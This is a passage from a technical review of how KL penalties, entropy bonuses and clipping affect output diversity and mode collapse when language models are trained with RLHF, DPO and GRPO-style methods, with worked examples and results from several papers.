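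### Choosing beta, or choosing the drift

Kirk and colleagues took their value from earlier work on summarisation and kept it because, in their early experiments, it balanced performance against over-optimisation of the reward model. *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, used 0.04. Some recent reasoning runs use 0.005 or less, and others drop the penalty. These values are hard to compare because the rewards are on different scales. A checker might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whereas a reward model's scores can spread over several points.

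Ziegler and colleagues avoided a fixed beta in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers to train language models on human comparisons. They chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust beta during training:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new beta = old beta × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Beta rises by up to 2% per update if the policy drifts beyond the target and falls by up to 2% if the policy stays short of it. This removes the problem of reward scale. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.63 leads to a beta of 0.1. If all the rewards were doubled, the controller would settle at 0.2 and the policy would be the same.

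Setting a target for KL divergence controls drift from the reference model but doesn't guarantee varied answers. Putting all the probability on B, which has a reference probability of 0.3, gives a divergence of log(1 / 0.3), or 1.20, so any target above that allows complete collapse. In general, collapsing onto one answer gives a divergence equal to the logarithm of 1 over its reference probability, which is small if that probability is already high. Early stopping also limits drift and has the same weakness.

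DPO has the same beta, because its loss is derived from the formula that expresses R(y) in terms of π* and π_ref. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the log Z terms cancel, leaving the DPO loss. If raters prefer B to A 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2. A perfect fit at beta 0.1, a common setting for DPO, then gives B odds of 4.4 to 1 over A, the same odds as in the table for that beta.

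The equivalence is weaker with real preference data. Developers usually collect one judgement per pair, not the hundreds that would reveal a 55% preference. If the only rater chose B, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's odds against A rise, whatever beta is. A larger beta makes the loss level off sooner but doesn't limit how far the policy can move. In practice, the limit has to come from other training pairs or the length of training.

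### What stronger penalties did to variety

The clearest evidence that a stronger penalty preserves variety comes from a very small model. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to write out a path from a given start to a given destination in a network of 100 nodes. They first trained it by SFT on random example paths, then by policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, with a reward of 1 for any valid path and 0 otherwise.

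Many pairs of nodes have several valid paths, all of which earn the same reward. Wang and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the model doesn't keep using these paths in their original proportions. Suppose two next nodes are both valid and the model picks each half the time. In any batch, it will happen to pick one more often, and training on that batch makes that node a little more likely. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, and nothing pulls them back towards an even split. On average each logit stays where it was, but the random movements make the probabilities less even over time. Under their theorem, the expected distance from an even choice among the valid nodes never shrinks, even after the model has stopped making mistakes.

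This differs from collapse onto the highest-scoring answer, because no answer here scores higher than another. The proof covers the plain method, which rewards every valid path. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so the reward produces no update when a group has no wrong answers. This part of the drift would therefore stop once every answer was correct.

With a penalty, training has a stable point. For each next node k that keeps any probability,

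π(k) ∝ π_ref(k) × exp( p(k) / beta )

where p(k) is the chance that choosing k leads to a valid path. This is the earlier optimum applied to one step, with the chance of success in place of the reward. Two nodes that are equally likely to succeed keep the proportions that they had in the reference model, so the penalty supplies the pull that was missing. But the theorem also allows a node to have a probability of zero. A policy never samples a node that it has dropped completely, and so the penalty can't bring it back.

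The experiments matched the theory. Wang and colleagues sampled the model 100 times for each pair of nodes and counted the distinct correct paths. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but kept losing variety until it produced only one path for each pair. Further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. Stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy. They also limited both overfitting and how much accuracy on new pairs could improve.

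Wang and colleagues call the penalty "double-edged" because its value depends on the reference model. The penalty stops a good option from disappearing if the reference model gives it a reasonable probability, but keeps it rare if the reference model gives it almost none. In the three-answer example, if the reference model had given B a probability of 0.003, with C taking up the difference, the optimum at beta 0.1 would give B only 4%, although B has the highest reward. The benefit therefore requires a reasonably capable base model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why studies disagree about whether the penalty helps. The requirement follows from the theorem, but their experiments all start from one SFT model and so do not test it.

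Mukobi and colleagues tested the penalty on a full-sized language model, LLaMA 7B, using a method called SuperHF instead of ordinary RLHF. SuperHF samples a batch of answers, keeps those that a reward model scores highest, trains the policy to imitate them, and repeats. The loss includes a KL penalty with the reference model as the first argument.

Two runs differed only in the KL coefficient. With a coefficient of 0, the model earned the highest rewards, but its answers became very similar to each other. At 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the similarity between answers barely changed from that of the original LLaMA model. Some of the trained models added irrelevant platitudes to every answer or claimed to work for a large technology company's support team, so the lost reward may not have been worth having.

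Mukobi and colleagues measured variety in an unusual way, which weakens the apparent result that the penalty kept nearly all the variety with very little loss of reward. They used METEOR, a machine translation score that compares the wording of two texts while allowing for some rephrasing, on pairs of answers from the same dataset. These would mostly be answers to different questions, so the score measures variety across prompts and could miss collapse within a prompt. The coefficient of 0.35 also isn't comparable with an RLHF beta, because it weighs the penalty against an imitation loss rather than a reward.

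The same team also tried coefficients from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, starting either from LLaMA or from a version trained with SFT on about 12,000 instructions. With the SFT version, a wider range of coefficients produced both high reward and low similarity. This fits the idea that the penalty works better with a capable reference model, though SFT also makes high rewards easier to reach.

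Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in the most direct test of ordinary RLHF. They repeated their summarisation training with betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Stronger penalties produced less variety among summaries of the same post, and the summaries were also generally worse, as judged by how often GPT-4 preferred them to the reference summaries.

This is hard to explain from the formula for the optimum, because as beta rises, the best policy moves towards the SFT model, whose summaries were much more varied than the RLHF model's. PPO probably didn't reach the optimum. That wouldn't be surprising, since when Mukobi and colleagues tuned PPO for their own comparison, 37% of the runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward over the course of training.

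Noise in the penalty may have contributed to the loss of diversity. Kirk and colleagues' set-up rescales the training signal to a standard size. At a high beta, that signal consists largely of noisy log-ratios, so the policy may keep taking full-sized steps in mostly random directions. The KL divergence that each run reached would help to test this. If the run at beta 1.0 ended with a small KL divergence from the SFT model but its outputs were still much less varied, this noise would be a poor explanation.

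## Why the KL-regularised optimum can itself be collapsed

PPO can lose variety by failing to reach its optimum, but the optimal policy may also lack variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider what training would produce with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They conclude that under common settings the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on one answer.

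### The odds between two answers

When one answer's probability under the best policy is divided by another's, Z cancels. Taking logarithms gives

log( π*(y1) / π*(y2) ) = log( π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2) ) + ( R(y1) − R(y2) ) / beta

GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse if it assigns high probability to every high-reward answer, and they use this formula to check when that happens.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a beta of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the reward difference divided by beta is 100, so the optimal policy favours the higher-reward answer by e^100 to 1, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1.

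If two answers have equal rewards, as two correct answers do in RLVR, the reward term is zero and their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever beta is. A base model that completes the square fifteen times as often as it uses calculus should still do so after training. This is collapse only in a weaker sense, because the optimum removes wrong answers but preserves the proportions among correct ones. It therefore can't explain why correct answers become less varied than they were in the reference model.

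When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, there is at most one beta that makes two answers equally likely:

beta = ( R(y2) − R(y1) ) / ( log π_ref(y1) − log π_ref(y2) )

In the earlier three-answer example, A has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.8, while B has 0.3 and 1.0. The optimal policy makes them equally likely when beta is 0.39. A larger beta favours A, which has the higher reference probability, and a smaller one favours B. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this kind of switch in a simulation with 100 possible answers. But a beta that makes one pair equally likely will usually leave other pairs unequal, so tuning it can't make all the good answers to a prompt equally likely.

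### Putting the reference model first

With either order of the distributions in the KL penalty, a language model can learn a varied distribution if the target is varied. A common explanation for collapse is that the order is at fault, since textbooks describe KL divergence as "mode seeking" with the policy first and "mass covering" with the target first. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this description comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated distribution. A single bell curve can't match two peaks, so it must either settle on one or spread over both, whereas a language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks.

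A penalty with the reference model first, known as forward KL, has a different optimum:

π*(y) = beta × π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers have the same denominator, so their odds relative to each other are again the same as under the reference model.

With unequal rewards, forward KL favours the top answer less strongly than the usual penalty does, but still heavily. In the three-answer example at beta 0.1, it gives A 21% and B 77%, compared with 18% and 82% under the usual penalty. At beta 0.01, A has a probability of 2.5% instead of almost zero, so a user would probably see it in a hundred draws but not in five. As beta falls, the odds of B over A grow roughly in proportion to 1/beta under forward KL, and exponentially in 1/beta under the usual penalty.

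### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to each training batch:

1. Sample answers from the policy and score them as usual.
2. Set a threshold for a good answer. With a checker, this can be a fixed score, and with a reward model, it can be an upper percentile of the batch.
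3. Among the good answers, find the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, z.
4. Replace the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + beta × log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ), and leave the other rewards unchanged.

The added term compensates for the low reference probability of an answer y. At the optimum, this probability cancels out, so every good answer gets the same weight, π_ref(z) × exp(R(z) / beta).

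In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0.8 makes A the anchor. At beta 0.1, B's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.85, and the best policy splits almost evenly between A and B. By design, MARA discards B's reward advantage over A, so the result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, only B would count as good, and the optimum would be the same as without MARA.

A tiny change in reward can make two correct solutions equally likely at the optimum. With reference odds of 15 to 1 and a beta of 0.001, the rarer one needs a bonus of only 0.0027.

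GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several betas and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and still followed the format as accurately.

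They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on 10,000 user prompts with a reward model. RLOO, the algorithm they used for MARA, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. For the test, they drew ten answers to each open-ended prompt and scored them with a different reward model. The last column gives an estimate of how many of the ten answers were meaningfully different.

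| Model | Test reward | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored higher on the test reward and on variety in wording, but it didn't recover the lost embedding distance. The differences in the number of distinct answers are only suggestive, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. Ordinary training had also barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little for MARA to restore.

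The third experiment used a model that writes molecules as text, with rewards for properties useful in a drug. In the main results, MARA raised the number of high-reward molecules found within 10,000 evaluations by about 4%, from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. At two other settings of the baseline's reward scale, MARA found more molecules in five comparisons and fewer in three.

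A further problem with MARA for ordinary text is that its target is even over strings of tokens rather than ideas. If one good idea has a thousand acceptable phrasings and another has ten, the first should appear a hundred times as often under this target. Longer answers usually have more possible phrasings, so the target may also favour length.

### Majorities and Soft Preference Learning

The same optimum affects how a model represents people who disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyses RLHF and DPO using social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into a collective decision.

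If a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, a Bradley–Terry model that fits them perfectly has a reward gap of log( p / (1 − p) ). Putting that gap into the formula for the optimum gives

odds at the optimum = reference odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/beta)

Training thus raises the majority's odds to the power 1/beta. At beta 0.1, an 80% majority's odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10, or about a million to 1. If the reference model favours neither answer, the policy therefore gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

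The effect is just as strong with several options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With a reference model that gives all four equal probability and a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. Likewise, if 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates, the optimal policy would favour classical geometry by 58 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, so it would rarely use coordinates even on a problem that only they can solve.

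Slocum and colleagues' remedy starts by splitting the KL divergence into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy − entropy

Cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers, so it is high when the policy writes things that the reference model finds unlikely. The KL penalty gives both parts the same weight. Soft Preference Learning gives them separate weights, alpha for entropy and beta for cross-entropy:

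J(π) = average reward + alpha × entropy − beta × cross-entropy

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(beta/alpha) × exp( R(y) / alpha ) / Z

When alpha equals beta, this is the ordinary KL penalty. A larger alpha is equivalent to keeping that penalty and adding an entropy bonus of weight alpha − beta. The bonus reduces the effect of reward gaps and evens out the reference model's preferences. With alpha at twice beta, reference odds of 9 to 1 between equally rewarded answers become 3 to 1. Under the ordinary KL penalty, they would stay at 9 to 1 for any beta.

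The optimum is the ordinary one with each whole answer's probability raised to the power beta/alpha and then rescaled. The ratio alpha/beta therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers, and unlike ordinary sampling temperature it never changes which answer is the most likely. Soft Preference Learning also has a version of the DPO loss:

−log σ( alpha × log( π(w | x) / π(l | x) ) − beta × log( π_ref(w | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) )

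If we ignore the reference model's influence, the policy at alpha 1 gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. Slocum and colleagues found that values between beta and 1 worked better. Much of the disagreement in preference data may be error, and raters disagreed 37% of the time on the dataset used for their chat experiments. Favouring the majority partly corrects such errors, as a vote does. The right alpha depends on how much of the disagreement is genuine, which we can't tell from the comparisons alone.

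In their chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. On all nine pairs, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature, and on six it also beat DPO with various rules for cutting off unlikely tokens. Large values of alpha lowered quality but, unlike high sampling temperatures, didn't produce mostly nonsense.

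In another experiment, models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% with 128 attempts, and matched DPO's 128-attempt score with only 84. This is partly because DPO repeated itself, with duplicates making up 30% to 40% of the solutions in its 128 attempts. Soft Preference Learning also made the models' confidence on multiple-choice questions better match their accuracy.

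### Matching preferences without the reference model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute more of the problem to the reference model. When beta is 1, training doesn't sharpen raters' preferences, but it still multiplies their odds by the reference model's odds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer tea to coffee, and the reference model suggests coffee 99 times as often as tea. The optimal policy then suggests coffee 98% of the time. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer practically disappears, preference collapse. It can occur even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and they prove that replacing KL with another divergence of the same general family doesn't remove the bias.

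Such lopsided odds seem to be normal for full-length answers. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability when Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect length is part of the reason, because a longer answer is usually far less likely than a shorter one, regardless of quality.

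Their alternative adds −log π(y) to the reward and leaves out the reference model:

J(π) = average of [ R(y) − log π(y) ]

π*(y) = exp( R(y) ) / Σ exp( R(y') )

The average of −log π(y) is the entropy, so this is Soft Preference Learning with alpha = 1 and beta = 0. Xiao and colleagues prove that −log π(y) is the only term of its kind that makes the policy match the reward model's preferences, apart from additions that don't change the optimum.

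Without a reference model, however, the policy wrote unnatural text. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model chooses between at each step, rose to 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. This happened because there are so many meaningless strings. With OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. If the reward model scored each meaningless one 20 points below a good answer, each would be 500 million times less likely than that answer, but together they would take almost all the probability.

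Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. The resulting policy should match preferences among the answers above the threshold. On pairs of sampled answers, this method reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

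Better matching didn't clearly increase variety. Llama-2-7B's reported entropy was lower than with the KL penalty in every setting. In the run that reached 1.57, it fell from 1.05 to 0.79 while the average length rose from 108 tokens to 254. These entropies look like averages per token, since values near 1 for a whole answer wouldn't fit the reported perplexities. The entropy of whole answers may have risen because the answers were longer, but users don't want that kind of variety.

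### Does expected reward cause collapse by itself?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the problem lies in maximising average reward at all. They study a simplified policy with one logit z_i for each possible answer i. An answer's advantage a_i is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, without any sampling, then

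rate of change of z_i = p_i × a_i

rate of change of log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

The more likely of two equally good answers gets a larger update, which makes it more likely still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the odds in its favour grow exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, even when the rewards are equal.

A small example supports part of this. Let A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The log-odds of A over B initially rise at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so A gains on B even though they have the same reward.

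But the growth is slower than exponential, because as C disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages of A and B approach zero. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A's odds over B have risen from 1.7 to about 3.8. They reach 9.5 when C has fallen to 0.1%, but this second stage takes about eight times as long as the first. The odds eventually grow roughly with the square root of training time. Under this equation the policy eventually collapses, but a real run may well stop long before then.

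The result also depends on the training method. The paper's abstract describes a different rule, under which log-odds change in proportion to the difference in reward. Natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, follows that rule in this simplified setting and would leave the odds between A and B unchanged.

Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected reward. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, however, and the equation for each logit becomes

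rate of change of z_i = p_i × [ a_i − beta × ( log( p_i / π_ref(i) ) − KL ) ]

where KL is the policy's current divergence from the reference model. For any beta above zero, training settles where every bracket is zero, which is the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse. If the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A and B end at their original odds of 5 to 3. At beta 0.1, that means 62.5% and 37.5%. Elsewhere in the paper, Sinha and colleagues say more cautiously that the penalty opposes collapse. That is right, though a very small beta opposes it only weakly.

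### Inverse probability scaling

Their correction divides an answer's reward by the policy's current probability of giving it. In the simplified setting, the factor p_i cancels:

rate of change of z_i = r_i − p_i × Σ r_k

Training stops changing the policy when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, A's logit initially stays the same while B's rises and C's falls. The policy keeps changing until A and B each have a probability of 50%.

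The GRPO version, IPS-GRPO, estimates the probabilities from each group of samples. Suppose a group of 16 contains 12 copies of one correct answer and 4 of another. Their frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, so their rewards become 1.33 and 4. The group's average is 2, so GRPO makes the common answer less likely and the rare one more likely. Plain GRPO would make no update here. A minimum frequency stops very rare answers from getting very large rewards.

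The table shows the corrections applied to the earlier three-answer example, with rewards of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2. Beta is 0.1 wherever it appears.

| Target | A | B | C | Effective answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Forward KL | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.94 |
| Soft Preference Learning, alpha 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.93 |
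| MARA, threshold 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.01 | 0.90 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.57 | 0.84 |
| Preference matching, no reference | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 2.86 | 0.77 |

The last two targets have the most variety partly because they keep C, the bad answer. Inverse probability scaling also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward would raise C's share from 10% to 24% without changing the differences between rewards. The method is therefore a poor fit for reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary, and a better fit for checkers that give wrong answers exactly 0.

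Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, all of which a program can list. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a KL penalty in every run, and measured the share of valid solutions that appeared among its samples. IPS-GRPO raised this share from 16% with plain GRPO to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions.

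These gains are large, but the first depended heavily on the settings. The 44% was the best of fifteen combinations of group size and minimum frequency. With groups of 4, the score was 18%, barely above plain GRPO, and one setting with groups of 32 gave 26%. Small groups give crude frequency estimates, and large ones can produce extreme rewards for rare answers.

In molecule design, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 high-reward molecules and the baseline found 5,695. On a harder task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and the baseline found one. GX-Chen and colleagues' baseline, which used the same kind of algorithm, found thousands on a task of the same name, but the target protein, reward formula and number of evaluations were all different. The near-total failure of the baseline in the IPS-GRPO comparison may therefore have more to do with that set-up than with expected reward.

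For essays or stories, the main difficulty is counting how often each answer occurs. If all 16 answers in a group are worded differently, each has a frequency of 1/16, so every reward grows by the same factor and the correction does nothing. The answers would first have to be clustered by meaning. Even in a grid-world test, where outcomes can be counted, the policy kept using both destinations but settled on a few routes to each.

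### The optimum, the path and the noise

These papers mix three causes of collapse that call for different remedies. The first is the optimum, the policy that a perfect run would reach, which depends on the rewards, the reference model and the weights in the objective. The second is the path, the way the probabilities change during training, which can cause collapse even if every update is exact. The third is sampling noise, the random drift from limited batches that Wang and colleagues analysed.

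The task of choosing 1 or 2 helps separate the effects of the optimum, the training path and noise. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the starting model's odds. The path described by Sinha and colleagues would favour whichever answer was more likely at the start, while noise could make either answer win. In GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs, nearly every policy ended with one answer, usually the one the starting model preferred. Neither the optimum nor the path alone can explain the runs that ended with the other answer, so noise probably played a part. Repeating the runs with much larger batches would test this, because the effect of noise should shrink while the other two stay the same.

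MARA's success on this task doesn't prove that the ordinary optimum caused the collapse either. MARA targets an even split, which is as far as possible from losing either answer. If the starting model strongly favoured 1, the ordinary optimum would keep those odds and leave 2 rare enough for a run of unlucky batches to remove it.

With a reward model and a small beta, the optimum itself is collapsed. Larger batches would then only bring the policy closer to a target with one dominant answer. The more direct remedy is to change the target, through a larger alpha, a threshold for good answers or a different reward.

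When these methods train on the policy's own samples, they need to be applied before the policy stops producing the answers they are meant to preserve. MARA can't add a bonus to an answer that never appears in a batch, and IPS-GRPO can't divide by that answer's frequency. The DPO version of Soft Preference Learning is less affected, because it trains on a fixed set of answers and can raise the probability of one that the policy has stopped producing.

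## Training without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the KL penalty. GRPO included it when first published, but Olmo 3's RLVR stage omits it. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that researchers now often use as a starting point, also omits it.

The DAPO paper argues that the penalty suits RLHF, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. A base model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move a long way, so a penalty on distance hinders it. The reward also comes from a program that checks final answers, and such a program has fewer errors to exploit than a reward model does.

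Their full recipe, applied to Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-32B, scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. Their plain GRPO run scored 30%. They tested several changes one after another, but not the removal of the KL penalty, so the gain isn't evidence for removing it.

Research papers from 2026 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) all train with DAPO's objective and no KL term. Sinha and colleagues kept the penalty in their IPS-GRPO runs, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, kept it in the objective for their own method, DMPO. These papers show what researchers copy from each other, but they are weak evidence about the largest developers, who publish much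 less about their training.

### What limits drift instead

Without a reference model, the main limit on drift is a clipping rule from PPO, which GRPO and DAPO also use. The training code samples a batch of answers, keeps a copy of the policy that wrote them as π_old, and then makes several updates on that batch. For each token it computes the ratio ρ = π / π_old and maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A )

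A is the answer's advantage over its group's average. With both bounds at 0.2, a token in a good answer stops getting updates once its probability has risen by 20%, and one in a bad answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

This limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but the next batch starts from a new π_old. A token whose probability grows by 20% per batch goes from 1% to over 90% in 25 batches. If the code makes only one update per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. The total drift then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. DAPO used a learning rate of one millionth and 16 updates per batch. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without a KL penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

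Clipping also affects variety directly. With a bound of 0.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% on one batch, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, so the bound doesn't restrict it. Common tokens can therefore come to dominate while rare ones grow slowly. In DAPO's runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 20%. DAPO raises the upper bound to 0.28, a change called clip-higher. It keeps the lower bound at 0.2 because a wider one would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

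With clip-higher, entropy no longer fell quickly during training. The AIME score rose from 36% to 38%, a gain of less than one problem on the 30-problem test, although the team averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Dynamic sampling, a later change that skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, helped much more, raising the score from 42% to 50%.

The effect on entropy seems to be general. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper clipping bound raised entropy and removing the lower bound reduced it. The clip range also affects how drift is spread across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared upper bounds of 0.2 and 0.28 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the tighter bound changed the model's predictions at fewer tokens, but changed those predictions more.

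### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities, as in Soft Preference Learning. Here the bonus applies at each token and has a weight c. The baseline in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets c to 0.001. A fixed value is hard to choose, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, calls the tuning "notoriously brittle". Adaptive versions change c during training to keep entropy above a target. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sets the target to the model's entropy before training, about 0.37 per token. These versions require tuning the target instead of c.

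Other methods add the bonus to each token's advantage. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", tended to have high entropy. Its method adds a capped entropy term to the advantage, giving more credit to tokens chosen at uncertain points. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead subtracts a multiple of the token's log-probability, which favours unlikely tokens, and adjusts the multiple during training.

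### Entropy, reward and covariance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, looked for a rule that connects entropy to accuracy. In runs without entropy control, entropy dropped sharply early on and accuracy levelled off as it ran out. They fitted the formula

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the test score, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Since exp(H) is the effective number of tokens the model chooses between, the score rises linearly as that number falls towards 1. The score reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, the score rises from 0.34 to 0.48 as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, but by only another 0.02 as entropy falls from 0.1 to zero.

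Entropy and accuracy both change steadily over a training run, so the fit doesn't prove that losing entropy causes the improvement. The constants also depend on the training method. Cui and colleagues' own remedies produced both higher entropy and higher scores, which a single curve with fixed constants can't describe.

Their explanation for the fall in entropy is easier to check. For a small update,

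change in H ≈ −Cov( log π(y), change in the logit of y )

A model that picks "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10% has an entropy of 0.325. Raising the logit of "river" by 0.1 lowers the entropy to about 0.306, while raising the logit of "thief" by 0.1 increases the entropy to about 0.345. In policy gradient training, the change in a token's logit is proportional to its advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens also tend to have high advantages. Cui and colleagues found that this pattern mostly held throughout training. According to *ENVS* (2026), they saw it with PPO, GRPO and two related algorithms.

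Their two remedies act on the tokens that contribute most to this covariance. For each token, the code subtracts the batch averages from the log-probability and the advantage, then multiplies the two results. Clip-Cov randomly selects a few of the tokens with high products and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest products. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which uses KL-Cov as a baseline, applies the penalty to two tokens in every ten thousand. The penalty measures drift from π_old, not from a frozen reference model, so, like clipping, it doesn't limit the total drift.

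The results come from verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training software that the team used. All scores are percentages.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reported average, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 38.6 |
| 7B, clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 79.2 | 38.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 80.4 | 40.4 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 80.8 | 40.6 |
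| 32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 |
| 32B, clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov's entropy was still more than ten times as high as GRPO's when GRPO's had levelled off. The gains are larger for the 32B model. The reported averages aren't plain means of the seven scores. If plain means are used, Clip-Cov is slightly ahead of KL-Cov at 7B.

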